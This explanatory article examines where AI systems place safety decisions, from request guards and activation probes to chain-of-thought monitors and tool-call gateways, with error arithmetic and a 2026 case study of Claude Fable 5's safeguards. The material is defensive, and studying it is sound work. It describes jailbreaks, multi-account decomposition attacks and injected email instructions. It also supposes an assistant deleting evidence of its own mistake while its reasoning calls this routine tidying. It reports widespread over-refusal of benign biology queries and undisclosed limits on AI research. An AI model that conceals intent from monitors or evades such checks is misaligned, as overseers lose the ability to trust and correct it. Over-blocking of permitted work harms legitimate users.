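# Where in an AI system's computation to place a safety decision

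## The points at which an AI system can judge harm

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini combine such a model with software that adds instructions, stores the conversation, connects the model to outside tools and shows the user a result. The companies that run these systems want them to decline some requests. For instance, a system should refuse to plan a cyberattack but should help an engineer stop one. So at some point after a request arrives and before it affects the world, a model or a program has to judge whether the request, the answer or the action is harmful under a stated policy. This is a harm judgment, and its place is the point in the computation where the system makes it.

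### One request, from text to effect

Suppose a firm gives its staff an assistant with access to the company mailbox, where it can search, read, send and delete. An office manager types "Clear out the old customer records". Some of those records concern a customer who is suing the firm, and the firm's lawyers have ordered staff to keep them. Nothing in the manager's request looks dangerous, and the order is in a register that the assistant cannot open.

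Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. The manager's six words are a small part of what the model receives. The operator, the company that runs the assistant, has put standing instructions before them, and the input also includes a description of each tool. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, these descriptions are added to the standing instructions and count as input tokens.

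Each token then becomes a long list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a token's list using the lists for the tokens before it, so the list for "records" comes to include information about "old" and "customer". These lists are the model's activations. Running them through all the layers once is called a forward pass.

At the top of the stack the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, $z$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

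$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that token $i$ comes next, and these probabilities together form the token distribution. The program draws one token from it, adds that token to the text and runs the layers again, repeating these steps to produce all of the model's output.

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. In the mailbox case, the model might write that it will treat anything before 2020 as old, search for it, and delete it. The manager never mentioned 2020, and "clear out" could have meant moving the records to an archive. The 2020 cutoff and the decision to delete first appear in words in the chain of thought.

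The text then leaves the model. An ordinary answer goes to the screen. A tool call is a structured command by which the model acts on other software. It names a tool and gives its arguments, such as a delete function and a list of message numbers. The model cannot run the command itself. In the sequence that OpenAI describes, the application sends the model a prompt with a list of tools, receives a tool call, executes the code and returns the output. The model then gives a final answer or makes further calls. The application's code therefore controls whether a proposed deletion is carried out. Tool output also brings in new text. The assistant's first search returns old emails that neither the manager nor the operator wrote, and these go through the model's layers like all other text.

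### Five places on the path

A system can judge harm at five places on this path.

| Place | Known at this place | Still preventable | Trace left |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request | The manager's words, earlier turns and perhaps the manager's role; no plan yet, and no list of messages | Everything: the model has written nothing and no tool has run | The request, the verdict and the rule or score behind it |
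| Activations | The model's internal processing of all text so far, including emails it has fetched | Whatever the model has not yet written and any call that has not yet run | A score for each token or request, without a stated reason |
| Chain of thought | The plan in words: the 2020 cut-off, the choice to delete | The answer and the deletion | Readable text, if the operator stores it |
| Token distribution | How likely a refusal, a question or a tool call is as the next piece of text | The next token and so all that follows | Only the chosen text, unless the system saves the probabilities |
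| Finished answer or action | The full answer, or the exact call with its message numbers; outside records too, if the check can open them | The display of the answer or this call; earlier calls have already run | The text or call, the verdict and what happened next |

The rows are only partly in time order. The request comes first and the finished action last, but the model computes new activations and a new token distribution at every token, including each token of the chain of thought. A check on activations can therefore run either once at the end of the prompt or at every token.

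Researchers have built systems at all of these places. The simplest is a filter on the request, often a guard model, which is a separate model that classifies text as harmful or harmless for another model. To judge activations, developers usually train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier, on labelled examples. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) describes a system that reads the activation at the last token of the prompt and refuses before the model has generated a word. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores every token instead. In one harmful session plotted in the paper, the score starts near zero, climbs as the request unfolds, and crosses the alert threshold partway through.

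In *Beyond Content Safety* (2026), a separate monitor checks each step of the chain of thought as the model writes it, and generation stops if the monitor judges a step unsafe. The monitor looks for six kinds of faulty reasoning, a broader target than harmful content. Judgments made at the token distribution usually have no separate detector. Instead, training has made a refusal the likely continuation of certain requests, or a program shifts the token probabilities while the model writes.

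*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses an exchange classifier to check the answer, reading it together with the request that prompted it. The team at Anthropic had found that attackers could get a model to answer in coded language that seemed innocent to a check that read only the answer. The exchange classifier reads the answer in batches as the model writes it, so this last check on the path can begin a little before the answer is finished. For actions, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts the check on the tool call, in a gateway between the agent and its tools.

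Other papers divide the path differently. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences, sorts them into those that act before, during and after the model's run. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists six stages, starting with training. Training shapes every later judgment, but it is not a point in the sense used here because there is no request to judge yet. The paper's list also includes rewriting the user's prompt to neutralise it, which can be done without judging whether the prompt is harmful.

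In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) classify these points by the decision made at each: whether to admit a request, how to handle it, whether there is enough evidence to answer it, and whether to release the answer. They point out that swapping the positions of the first and last decisions would change what each can control. A check on the manager's request could prevent every later action, but it would have only six vague words to go on. By the time of the delete call, a check can use the message numbers, but the assistant has already searched the mailbox and read private emails.

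Even the last check can lack the fact needed to judge harm. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes cases where an action breaks a rule because of something the model never sees, such as the lawyers' order in the example. Reading the activations or the chain of thought won't reveal a legal hold that was never in the model's input. The paper proposes a separate enforcement layer with access to the organisation's records.

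### Evidence, verdict and enforcement

A "classifier that blocks harmful requests" usually has three parts. The first reads evidence, the second turns the evidence into a verdict, and the third acts on the verdict. This last step is enforcement, which may mean blocking, rewriting or pausing.

The probes that Google DeepMind built for its Gemini models show the joints. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, take the activations $X$ that the model has computed for a prompt anyway, and flag the prompt when

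$$\sigma(f(X) + b) > \tau$$

where $f$ is the probe, $b$ is a constant, $\sigma$ squeezes the result to a number between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is the threshold, the score above which a case counts as harmful. The evidence is $X$ and the verdict is the comparison with $\tau$. What follows is up to other software, which can run a countermeasure in place of the normal answer. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), a report from an association of AI developers, keeps the same distance between detection and intervention. Its interventions range from changing a response to ending the session or sending the case to a human reviewer.

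A safety check can flag an exchange for further review without blocking it. In a cascade, a check that uses little compute runs on all traffic and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. Cunningham and colleagues tested a cascade that sent about a tenth of traffic to the second check. Because the first check only escalates exchanges, its designers could let it flag many harmless ones.

Systems can also fail where their components connect. In *Monitor-Validity Failures*, Liao (2026) reproduced a fault in NeMo Guardrails, a software framework for putting checks around language models. A detector found the forbidden pattern and returned a positive result, but the framework let the output through because no code connected the result to the decision to block. Liao confirmed 18 failures along the path from evidence to decision, across 11 groups of projects. Some occurred earlier in that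 path. For example, a guardrail could inspect one field of the request while the relevant text was in another. A better detector would have fixed none of the 18 failures. Liao chose cases for their reproducibility, so the count doesn't measure how common such faults are.

Sometimes a setting lets an action run despite a decision to deny it. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) studies a service that rules on an agent's tool calls. In its "observe" mode, a call that the policy forbids is recorded as denied but still runs. An allowed action can also fail to run. When Shaw deliberately crashed, froze or slowed parts of the system, 287 of 155,946 requests left a recorded decision that never reached the program waiting for it. An auditor who reads "allowed" in such a log therefore cannot conclude that the action took place.

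How evidence reaches the verdict can matter as much as the quality of the checks. When Zhou and colleagues left every check in their system in place and removed only the link that carried earlier evidence to the release decision, the accuracy of that decision fell from 96.0% to 69.5%. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) argues that a language model serving as a judge can identify the evidence as mixed and still return a one-sided verdict, because the permitted labels require one. It recommends that the judge propose a verdict and a separate, simple controller decide whether to commit to it.

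In the mailbox example, one program could read the chain of thought and flag the plan as going beyond the request, while a gateway in front of the mail server holds the delete call until a person has reviewed it. Trained refusal is the exception because the model's own computation does all three jobs at once, so there is no separate verdict to log.

### Errors, refusals and jailbreaks

A classifier is a program that sorts its input into classes, here harmful and harmless. Its two kinds of error are measured by recall, the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging can raise both rates but can't reduce either, so a figure for one means little without the other.

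Alfano and colleagues, for example, set their probe's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a calibration set. They then measured a recall of 93.1%, but over "chunks" (single requests, actions or explanations within a session) rather than whole sessions. Anyone comparing two products has to check whether their figures use the same units.

Over-refusal is an outcome in which a harmless request is refused or blocked, so the user does not get help. A false positive leads to over-refusal only if the system enforces that judgment, so a cascade can tolerate many false positives at its first stage. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) measured the trade-off between the two kinds of error by filtering requests to a small language model. Of 720 prompts labelled harmful, the model answered 527 without the filter and 17 with it. Of 250 harmless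 prompts, the number that went unanswered rose from 3 to 27. When they let doubtful prompts through and reviewed the answers instead, 40 harmful prompts were answered and only 10 harmless ones were not. The harmless prompts came from a test set written to resemble harmful ones, so over-refusal would probably be less common in everyday use.

A jailbreak is an input designed to make a system give help it is meant to refuse. Wang and colleagues count a jailbreak as successful only if the guard lets the exchange pass and the model also produces harmful content, so a prompt that passes the guard but is refused by the model has failed. They therefore report how often attacks pass the guard separately from how often attacks succeed against the whole system. A related measure, harmful exposure, is the share of all incoming turns that end with a harmful response shown to the user. It depends on how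 much of the traffic is harmful.

### Three settings and three standards

The question of where to place a safety decision comes up in three settings, and the evidence differs between them. The most familiar is refusing requests for harmful text, where the harm lies in the answer. With agents, which are models that act through tools, the harm lies in what the model's actions do. The office manager is honest and the assistant's closing message may be polite, but the deletion destroys evidence in a lawsuit. The instruction may also come from an email that the assistant reads, rather than from the user.

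In the third setting, deception, the model may hide what it is doing. Suppose the assistant sent a customer the wrong file last month and now deletes the message that shows the mistake, while its chain of thought describes the deletion as routine tidying. The Frontier Model Forum warns that models may learn to write reasoning that looks benign while concealing harmful intent. A check that relies on the written reasoning would allow the deletion.

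In each setting, the place where a system judges harm has to meet three standards, including robustness and auditability. Robustness is how well the judgments made there hold up when people try to defeat them, or when the traffic no longer resembles the examples developers used to build the check. Auditability is whether someone else can later establish the system's input, conclusion and action. Zhou and colleagues record the policy, evidence and outcome for every decision, including decisions to let a request pass.

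A safety check uses computing power, and it can add delay and block harmless work. The computing power needed varies enormously with where the check is placed. Kramár and colleagues estimate that having a second model of similar ability read all traffic could double the cost of running the first. Alfano and colleagues found that their probe slowed output by 0.6% with 64 simultaneous users, though the probe ran on its own graphics processor.

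## Stating the decision and the cost of errors before choosing a place

The same detector can suit one system and fail another because the worst outcomes differ. A public chatbot might show someone a dangerous answer, while the mailbox assistant might make a deletion that nobody can reverse. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by Microsoft and the AI company Goodfire, recommends comparing designs under each deployment's own limits on harm and delay instead of following a universal rule for placement. A team therefore has to write those limits down first.

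### Five questions, in order

1. Which harm should the system prevent, and under what written policy?
2. Who is the adversary: the user, the writer of some other text the model reads, or the model itself?
3. Who holds the model's weights?
4. Can anyone undo the harm?
5. How late can the verdict come?

The policy has to be written first because nobody can count errors without it. A false positive is a flag on something the policy allows, and "block dangerous cybersecurity requests" doesn't specify what is allowed. For example, finding a flaw in a program is the first step towards both fixing the flaw and exploiting it. Sometimes the policy has to depend on who is asking. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes sorting generated content into risk categories, then checking whether the user has the verification each category requires, such as proof of working at a recognised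 institution. A check without access to the user's credentials cannot apply such a policy, however accurately it classifies the text.

The second answer determines which text the check has to cover. The office manager's case has no adversary, but a hostile user can keep trying. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers get past safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a 7% success rate per attempt would produce that result, so a detector's recall on single prompts can greatly overstate its protection against a persistent user. If the danger is an instruction hidden in an email, a filter on the user's message checks the wrong text. If the model itself may be hiding something, the check needs evidence that the model doesn't write, such as the application's record of which commands ran.

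The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. A company that hosts its model keeps the weights on its own servers and can pass every request through its filters. When a developer publishes the weights, an external filter works only if the person running the model chooses to use it. A criminal can leave out every check, while a hospital can install checks at all five places, including the activations, which customers of a hosted model usually cannot read.

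A model keeps its refusal training when its weights are downloaded, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that users can bypass built-in safeguards by jailbreaking or further training, and that nobody can recall a model after its release. GovAI, an AI policy research institute, lists five current practices in *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026). Two of them, monitoring and access control, work only if the model's operator chooses to use them. The *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a filter on a hosted model may keep an ability from attackers for only about that long.

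The answers to the last two questions determine whether the check must come before the effect. If the assistant moves the customer records to an archive, the firm can move them back, and a review the next morning may be soon enough. If it deletes them and there is no backup, only a check before the deletion helps. Disclosing dangerous instructions is also irreversible once somebody has read them. Timing is harder in chat because users expect to see words as the model produces them. Hu and colleagues note that a check on the response must either hold back the text or withdraw it after the user has started reading.

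### When harm is rare, most flags are wrong

Suppose 100 of every 1,000,000 exchanges are harmful. A detector with 95% recall finds 95 of them and misses 5. Its false-positive rate determines how many of the 999,900 harmless exchanges it also flags.

| | False-positive rate 0.1% | False-positive rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | about 1,000 | about 9,999 |
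| All flags | about 1,095 | about 10,094 |
| Share of flags that are right | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| Human review at five minutes a flag | 91 hours | 841 hours |

The share of flags that are right is called precision. With recall $r$, false-positive rate $f$ and a share $\pi$ of harmful exchanges, it is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

For half of the flags to be right in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or one in 10,500 harmless exchanges. Test sets can hide this problem, because on a set where half the cases are harmful, the detector with the 1% false-positive rate would be right in 99% of its flags.

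At a 1% false-positive rate, a single flag cannot justify banning a user or reporting one to the police, since about 99 of every 100 flags would be for harmless exchanges. A large service also couldn't have people review every flag, because at 100 million exchanges a day this would take more than 10,000 people working eight-hour days. Longer sessions are more likely to be flagged by mistake. If errors were independent, a harmless session of 50 exchanges would have a 39% chance of at least one flag at the 1% rate, and a 5% chance at 0.1%.

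The same detector can still serve as the first stage of a cascade. If a second check with the same error rates is applied to its 10,094 flags, and the two checks err independently, about 190 flags remain, of which 90 are correct, and overall recall falls to about 90%. In practice their errors will overlap, because if one classifier wrongly flags a toxicology student's question, the next may well flag it too.

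### Usefulness under a ceiling on exposure

Precision describes the detector, and a user meets the whole system. Hu and colleagues therefore score the final outcome of every turn, meaning one user prompt and whatever the system shows in return. With $N$ incoming turns, their two main measures are

$$\text{usefulness} = \frac{\text{shown, harmless and relevant responses}}{N}$$

$$\text{harmful exposure} = \frac{\text{shown harmful responses}}{N}$$

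A refusal counts as relevant here if it refers to what the person asked. A generic refusal does not count, and neither does a hard block, where the user sees only a standard notice. A team needs to measure both harmful exposure and usefulness because a system that blocks everything has no harmful exposure but is also useless.

Their rule is to set a ceiling on harmful exposure, discard every design that exceeds it, and choose the most useful of the rest. Suppose the model answers every request in the same million exchanges and all its answers are relevant. Filter A, with 95% recall and a 0.1% false-positive rate, lets 5 harmful answers through, and usefulness is 99.89%. Filter B, with 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, lets 1 harmful answer through, and usefulness is 98.99%. If the ceiling is ten harmful answers per million, both filters qualify and A is chosen because it is more useful,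 but if the ceiling is two, only B qualifies.

Moving from A to B prevents 4 harmful answers and loses about 9,000 harmless ones, or 2,250 for each harmful answer prevented. That trade-off would be reasonable for blocking instructions that could start an epidemic, but strange for blocking insults. A single ceiling for all harms can't reflect this difference, so a team with several kinds of harm to prevent should set several ceilings. When Hu and colleagues applied the rule to their own measurements, the best placement changed as the ceiling fell.

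A very low ceiling is also hard to verify. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a team must label about 300,000 randomly chosen turns and find no harmful responses to be 95% confident that exposure is below ten per million.

### What may follow a flag

How much a false positive costs depends on the enforcement behind it.

| After a flag | What a harmless user loses | What a harmful user still gets | When it fits |
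|---|---|---|---|
| Block | The whole answer | Nothing from this request | Severe harm, or very few false flags |
| Rewrite | Some detail | The harmless part of the answer | An answer exists, and its harmful part is separable |
| Hand over to a weaker model | Some quality | Whatever the weaker model can and will provide | The harm requires the stronger model's abilities |
| Ask a human | Time | Nothing, if the reviewer decides correctly | Few flags, and an action that can wait |
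| Log | Some privacy | The full answer | Reversible harm, or misuse visible only across many requests |

Rewriting needs a second check because the new text may also be harmful. In the system Hu and colleagues tested, a model gets one attempt at a safe version, the original filter checks it, and the system blocks it if the filter flags it again. Some rewritten answers on subjects close to self-harm left out information about crisis services, so an answer can be harmless and on topic but still lack what the person most needed.

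An operator can use logs to respond to a pattern. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes how a provider might warn a user after repeated flags, then reduce or end their access. The guide also cautions that monitoring can compromise privacy.

### Claude Fable 5, June to September 2026

Anthropic had to make most of these choices in public when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, but it has stronger safeguards and anyone could use it. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted partners because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. SC Media reported that Fable 5's cyber safeguard is a cascade in which the first stage screens the model's activations and a classifier makes the final decision on whatever that stage flags.

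At launch, requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or suspected distillation (using a model's output to train a competitor) went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that an answer from Opus 4.8 was far better for the user than a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the checks cover everything the model reads, so a web page or an uploaded file can trigger the switch. If a user has turned switching off, the conversation pauses instead.

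Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to block requests it knew were probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, which it made much larger than at any earlier launch. Anthropic argues that most jailbreaks are narrow, so an attacker who gets slightly past the boundary reaches the harmless requests inside the margin, not the dangerous ones.

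The written policy behind the cyber classifiers has four categories, which Anthropic published with examples when the model returned in July after a suspension:

- Prohibited use, such as ransomware, offers far more to attackers than to defenders. The classifiers should block all of it.
- High-risk dual use is work that both attackers and security professionals do, such as penetration testing or writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). Anthropic blocks it until it can better confirm who is asking.
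- Low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, leans towards defence. The margin still blocks a large fraction of it.
- Benign use, such as debugging and installing patches, should pass.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with a safety margin so wide that it blocked almost all biology queries. The company considered allowing misuse a worse error than blocking legitimate queries, because misuse could be catastrophic. Building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months.

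Users complained at once. *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* recounts that a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked "What is protein?" and got the weaker model, though the question soon worked normally. Andrej Karpathy, a prominent researcher who had just joined Anthropic, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Goldman also reported that an Anthropic spokesperson apologised for separate, undisclosed limits on AI research. The spokesperson said the company was working to reduce false positives as fast as possible. In an interview before the backlash, Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, research and labs, had acknowledged that the safeguards would block some benign requests at first, but said the company wanted to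 make the model available safely as soon as it could.

The average of fewer than 5% of sessions hides large differences between subjects. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that one outside tester, Vals AI, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Fable 5 scored 75.14% on the firm's overall index when Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, and 74.92% when refusals counted as failures. On a test of graduate-level science, counting refusals as failures lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56%. Handing refused questions to a weaker model therefore preserved most of the value of those answers, but biologists were still paying for a model that refused most of their questions.

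Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. According to CyberScoop, the government reasoned that foreign adversaries could do the same. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it acknowledged that the classifier flagged more harmless requests in routine coding and debugging. Access resumed on July 1. Anthropic could withdraw the models and change the filter within three weeks because it hosts them, which a developer of open weights cannot do.

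Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, objected that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. In *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that the filter slows defenders while attackers use open-weight and foreign models. Anthropic's tests support that argument for the reported technique, since every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and several weaker Claude models. The tests do not support it for flaws that only a model of Fable's strength can find, which are the flaws the margin is meant to keep attackers from finding.

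Anthropic narrowed the margin over the summer. In August it rewrote the biology classifier's rules to spell out harmless uses and retrained the classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Fable 5 now answers most questions about lab results or symptoms, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design go to a newer fallback, Opus 5. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, with about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) linked the change to a major complaint from developers, some of whom wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. Anthropic had told Axios in June that it was starting conservatively and would improve over time.

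Part of the September reduction came from a policy change. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that users may now ask the model to find vulnerabilities, though not to write exploits for them. The 60% figure therefore reflects both a more precise detector and a narrower definition of harm. It also measures only how often the safeguards intervene, so customers cannot use it to work out how many harmful requests get through.

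## Judging the request before the model runs

Anthropic's four categories of cyber request are a written policy, and a program has to apply it to each request. The program can run as soon as the request arrives, before the protected model computes anything. Developers have two main ways to build it. They can train a classifier on examples that people have sorted under the policy, or they can give the policy to a language model and have it judge each request.

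### From a policy to a verdict

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to train a safety classifier. People label thousands of examples as safe or unsafe under a policy, then train the classifier to predict those labels. The classifier isn't given the policy itself, so it has to learn the boundary from how the safe and unsafe examples differ. If the policy lets nurses ask about fatal doses but no example shows a nurse asking, the classifier has no reliable way to learn the exception.

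Many guard models are small language models that answer "safe" or "unsafe". The operator can use the probability of "unsafe" as the score and compare it with a threshold. Moving the threshold takes no training, but changing the policy requires labelling new examples and training the model again.

Good labels are expensive, so some developers have language models generate them. In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues at the bank Capital One (2026) started from public safety datasets and had models write several policies for each category of harm, with different wording and scope. They paired each request with policies from its own category and from others, then had models produce the verdicts and reasons. The team kept twenty categories out of the training data to test the guard on unfamiliar policies. These policies came from the same pipeline as the training policies, so the test can't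 show how the guard would handle a policy from a real compliance department.

### Guards that read the policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025, in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The guard takes a policy and the text to classify, reasons about them in writing and gives a verdict, so an operator can change what it blocks by editing the policy. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* includes a policy of about a page that the firm wrote for this guard. The policy distinguishes asking for harmful help from mentioning a sensitive subject, lists nine kinds of harm and gives six worked examples.

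Kazemi Rad and colleagues compared their guard with several others on the same hardware. They averaged F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, over five public test sets and their own.

| Guard | Policy | F1 (%) | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion weights | Fixed in training | 74.6 | 0.83 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | Fixed in training | 78.7 | 1.44 |
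| AdaGuard, 4 billion, no written reasoning | Read at run time | 89.3 | 2.64 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on hard cases only | Read at run time | 90.3 | 7.45 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low reasoning | Read at run time | 90.5 | 8.12 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, medium reasoning | Read at run time | 90.0 | 22.12 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high reasoning | Read at run time | 82.0 | 62.97 |

Longer reasoning did not help gpt-oss-safeguard here. The high setting took almost eight times as long as the low one and scored 8.5 points lower. AdaGuard's training suggests why the gains from reasoning are small. Late in training, when the model chose to reason about a verdict, the reasoning corrected a wrong verdict about 23% of the time and changed a right one to a wrong one about 17% of the time.

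The two guards with fixed policies date from 2024 and apply their makers' definitions of harm, so their scores are a poor guide to what a small classifier could do with an operator's own labels. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) also treats the two cases separately, and describes published guard models as unreliable across tasks when they haven't been tuned for the task at hand.

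Delays measured in different papers are not comparable. Llama Guard 3, for example, took 0.83 seconds in Capital One's test and 0.029 seconds in *RealGuard* (2026). In the *RealGuard* tests, a guard that wrote out its reasoning took 0.79 seconds, while RealGuard, which reasons in its activations without producing text, took 0.06 seconds and was slightly more accurate on requests. The operator then has no written explanation unless one is generated afterwards, which takes more time. The guard in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) ran 133 times faster than its text-writing teacher when it returned only a verdict, but 3.5 times faster when it also reconstructed its reasons.

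An editable policy is useful only if the guard applies it correctly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this by giving them 1,000 conversations with matching policies and asking which rules each conversation broke.

| Share of cases with exactly the right set of rules | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | In an invented policy framework |
|---|---|---|---|
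| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

Finding every one of about six broken rules is much harder than deciding whether to block, so these figures are not error rates for blocking. The fall from 38.6% to 2.0% should still worry anyone whose policy contains exceptions. Judging one rule at a time, with the relevant exceptions attached, recovers most of the loss but requires a separate run for every rule. Extra reasoning also improved GPT-5.5's results on the harder policies, though it barely changed them on independent rules.

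OpenAI uses both kinds of guard. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall flag content on those subjects, and an internal reasoning guard called Safety Reasoner reviews it. OpenAI often launches a product with a strict policy and relaxes it later. Relaxing the policy takes less time than retraining a classifier. In some launches before October 2025, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute.

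### What an early check offers

A request blocked at this point produces no output or tool calls, and the operator pays only for running the guard. Users also may not notice the delay the guard adds. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a guard can finish while the model is still processing the prompt, before the user expects to see any words.

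The guard is separate from the protected model, so an operator can put it in front of a model that another company hosts, and replace either one without retraining the other. A trick that defeats the model's refusal training may still fail against the guard. But the guard also reads the attacker's text, which may manipulate it too. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which a user's message tries to make the model say "access granted" against its instructions. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model resisted in 51% of cases and the larger in 73%. OpenAI ran this test in chat, which is not the models' intended use, so the rates may differ when the models classify text.

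The log contains the request, the policy version, the score, the threshold and the action. An auditor can run the same guard on the stored request and check whether the verdict matches. A reasoning guard also records its written reasoning, but OpenAI warns that this can include invented content that does not reflect the policy the guard was given, so the auditor has to check the reasoning against the policy.

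### Adding a warning instead of blocking

The guard can also pass its findings to the protected model. In *Safety Context Injection*, Xu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put a short safety report before the user's prompt. In the lighter version, a guard with 4 billion weights labels the request. The system refuses requests labeled "unsafe". For those labeled "safe" or "controversial", it adds about 28 tokens stating the label and any risk categories. In the heavier version, an agent investigates the request with several tools, including a search for known jailbreak patterns, and writes a report that averages roughly 190 to 300 tokens, depending on which model runs the agent.

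Against Qwen3-Thinking, a reasoning model, one attack that disguises the harmful request succeeded 98% of the time without a defence, 67% with the light version and 1% with the best heavy one. An attack that builds up a story over several turns was harder to stop. Its success rate fell from 100% to 69% with the light version and to about 50% with the heavy one. These figures include requests that the guard blocked outright, so they don't isolate the effect of the report. They also count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success. One attack was counted as successful 82% of the time, although a separate judge gave the answers the lowest possible harm score on average. Xu and colleagues tested only attack prompts, so their results don't show how often a report makes the model refuse a harmless request.

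A mistaken report may make the model's response worse. In one case, a user asked about identity theft methods and presented the request as teaching material. The light guard reported "safe" with no risks, and the model went on to praise the user's work. When the heavier version flagged the request, the model discussed prevention instead. An operator could reduce the danger of false reassurance by adding a report only when the guard finds a risk.

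### What the request doesn't contain

Judging a request before the model runs means predicting what the model will produce. The model might refuse a hostile question or answer it incorrectly, and, as Artificial Analysis notes, a harmless prompt to an image generator can still produce an inappropriate picture.

Nor does the text show whether a dual-use request is legitimate, since a security tester and a criminal can type the same sentence.

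A user can also spread harm over several requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) gives the example of people who obtained remote jobs under false identities. They asked a model for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as any applicant might. Each request looks harmless on its own, so the service needs to keep a record of earlier requests and evaluate them together.

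Sun and colleagues studied the limits of such memory. They built 91 tasks that models refuse when asked to do the whole task, split them into 365 harmless-looking pieces, and collected 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces. A service that knows which requests come from one person can track what that person has received and withhold the last piece. This is harder when an attacker uses accounts that the service cannot connect and combines the answers elsewhere.

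Suppose three accounts each ask for one piece of a harmful task. The accounts may belong to three strangers or to one attacker, but the service receives the same requests either way, so any rule it follows will lead to the same decisions. Checking the model's activations or answers wouldn't help, because the model computes both from those same requests.

None of the ten defences Sun and colleagues tested stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of the innocent requests for these pieces and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. An attacker who adapted based on which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who followed a fixed plan. Memory still helps against attackers who use one account. Against those who use several, a service needs measures that don't rely on the text of requests, such as reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts.

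### The computational limit on filters

In principle, a single request can also defeat a filter that has much less computing power than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved this under a cryptographic assumption in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They consider a source that can produce a great many different innocent prompts, and a filter that must accept nearly all of them. For any such source, there exist a model and a second source whose prompts make that model produce harmful output, and no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

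The assumption is that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that somebody can make quickly but that take a long time to solve, even with many computers working in parallel. In the best-known kind, the solver must compute

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq$$

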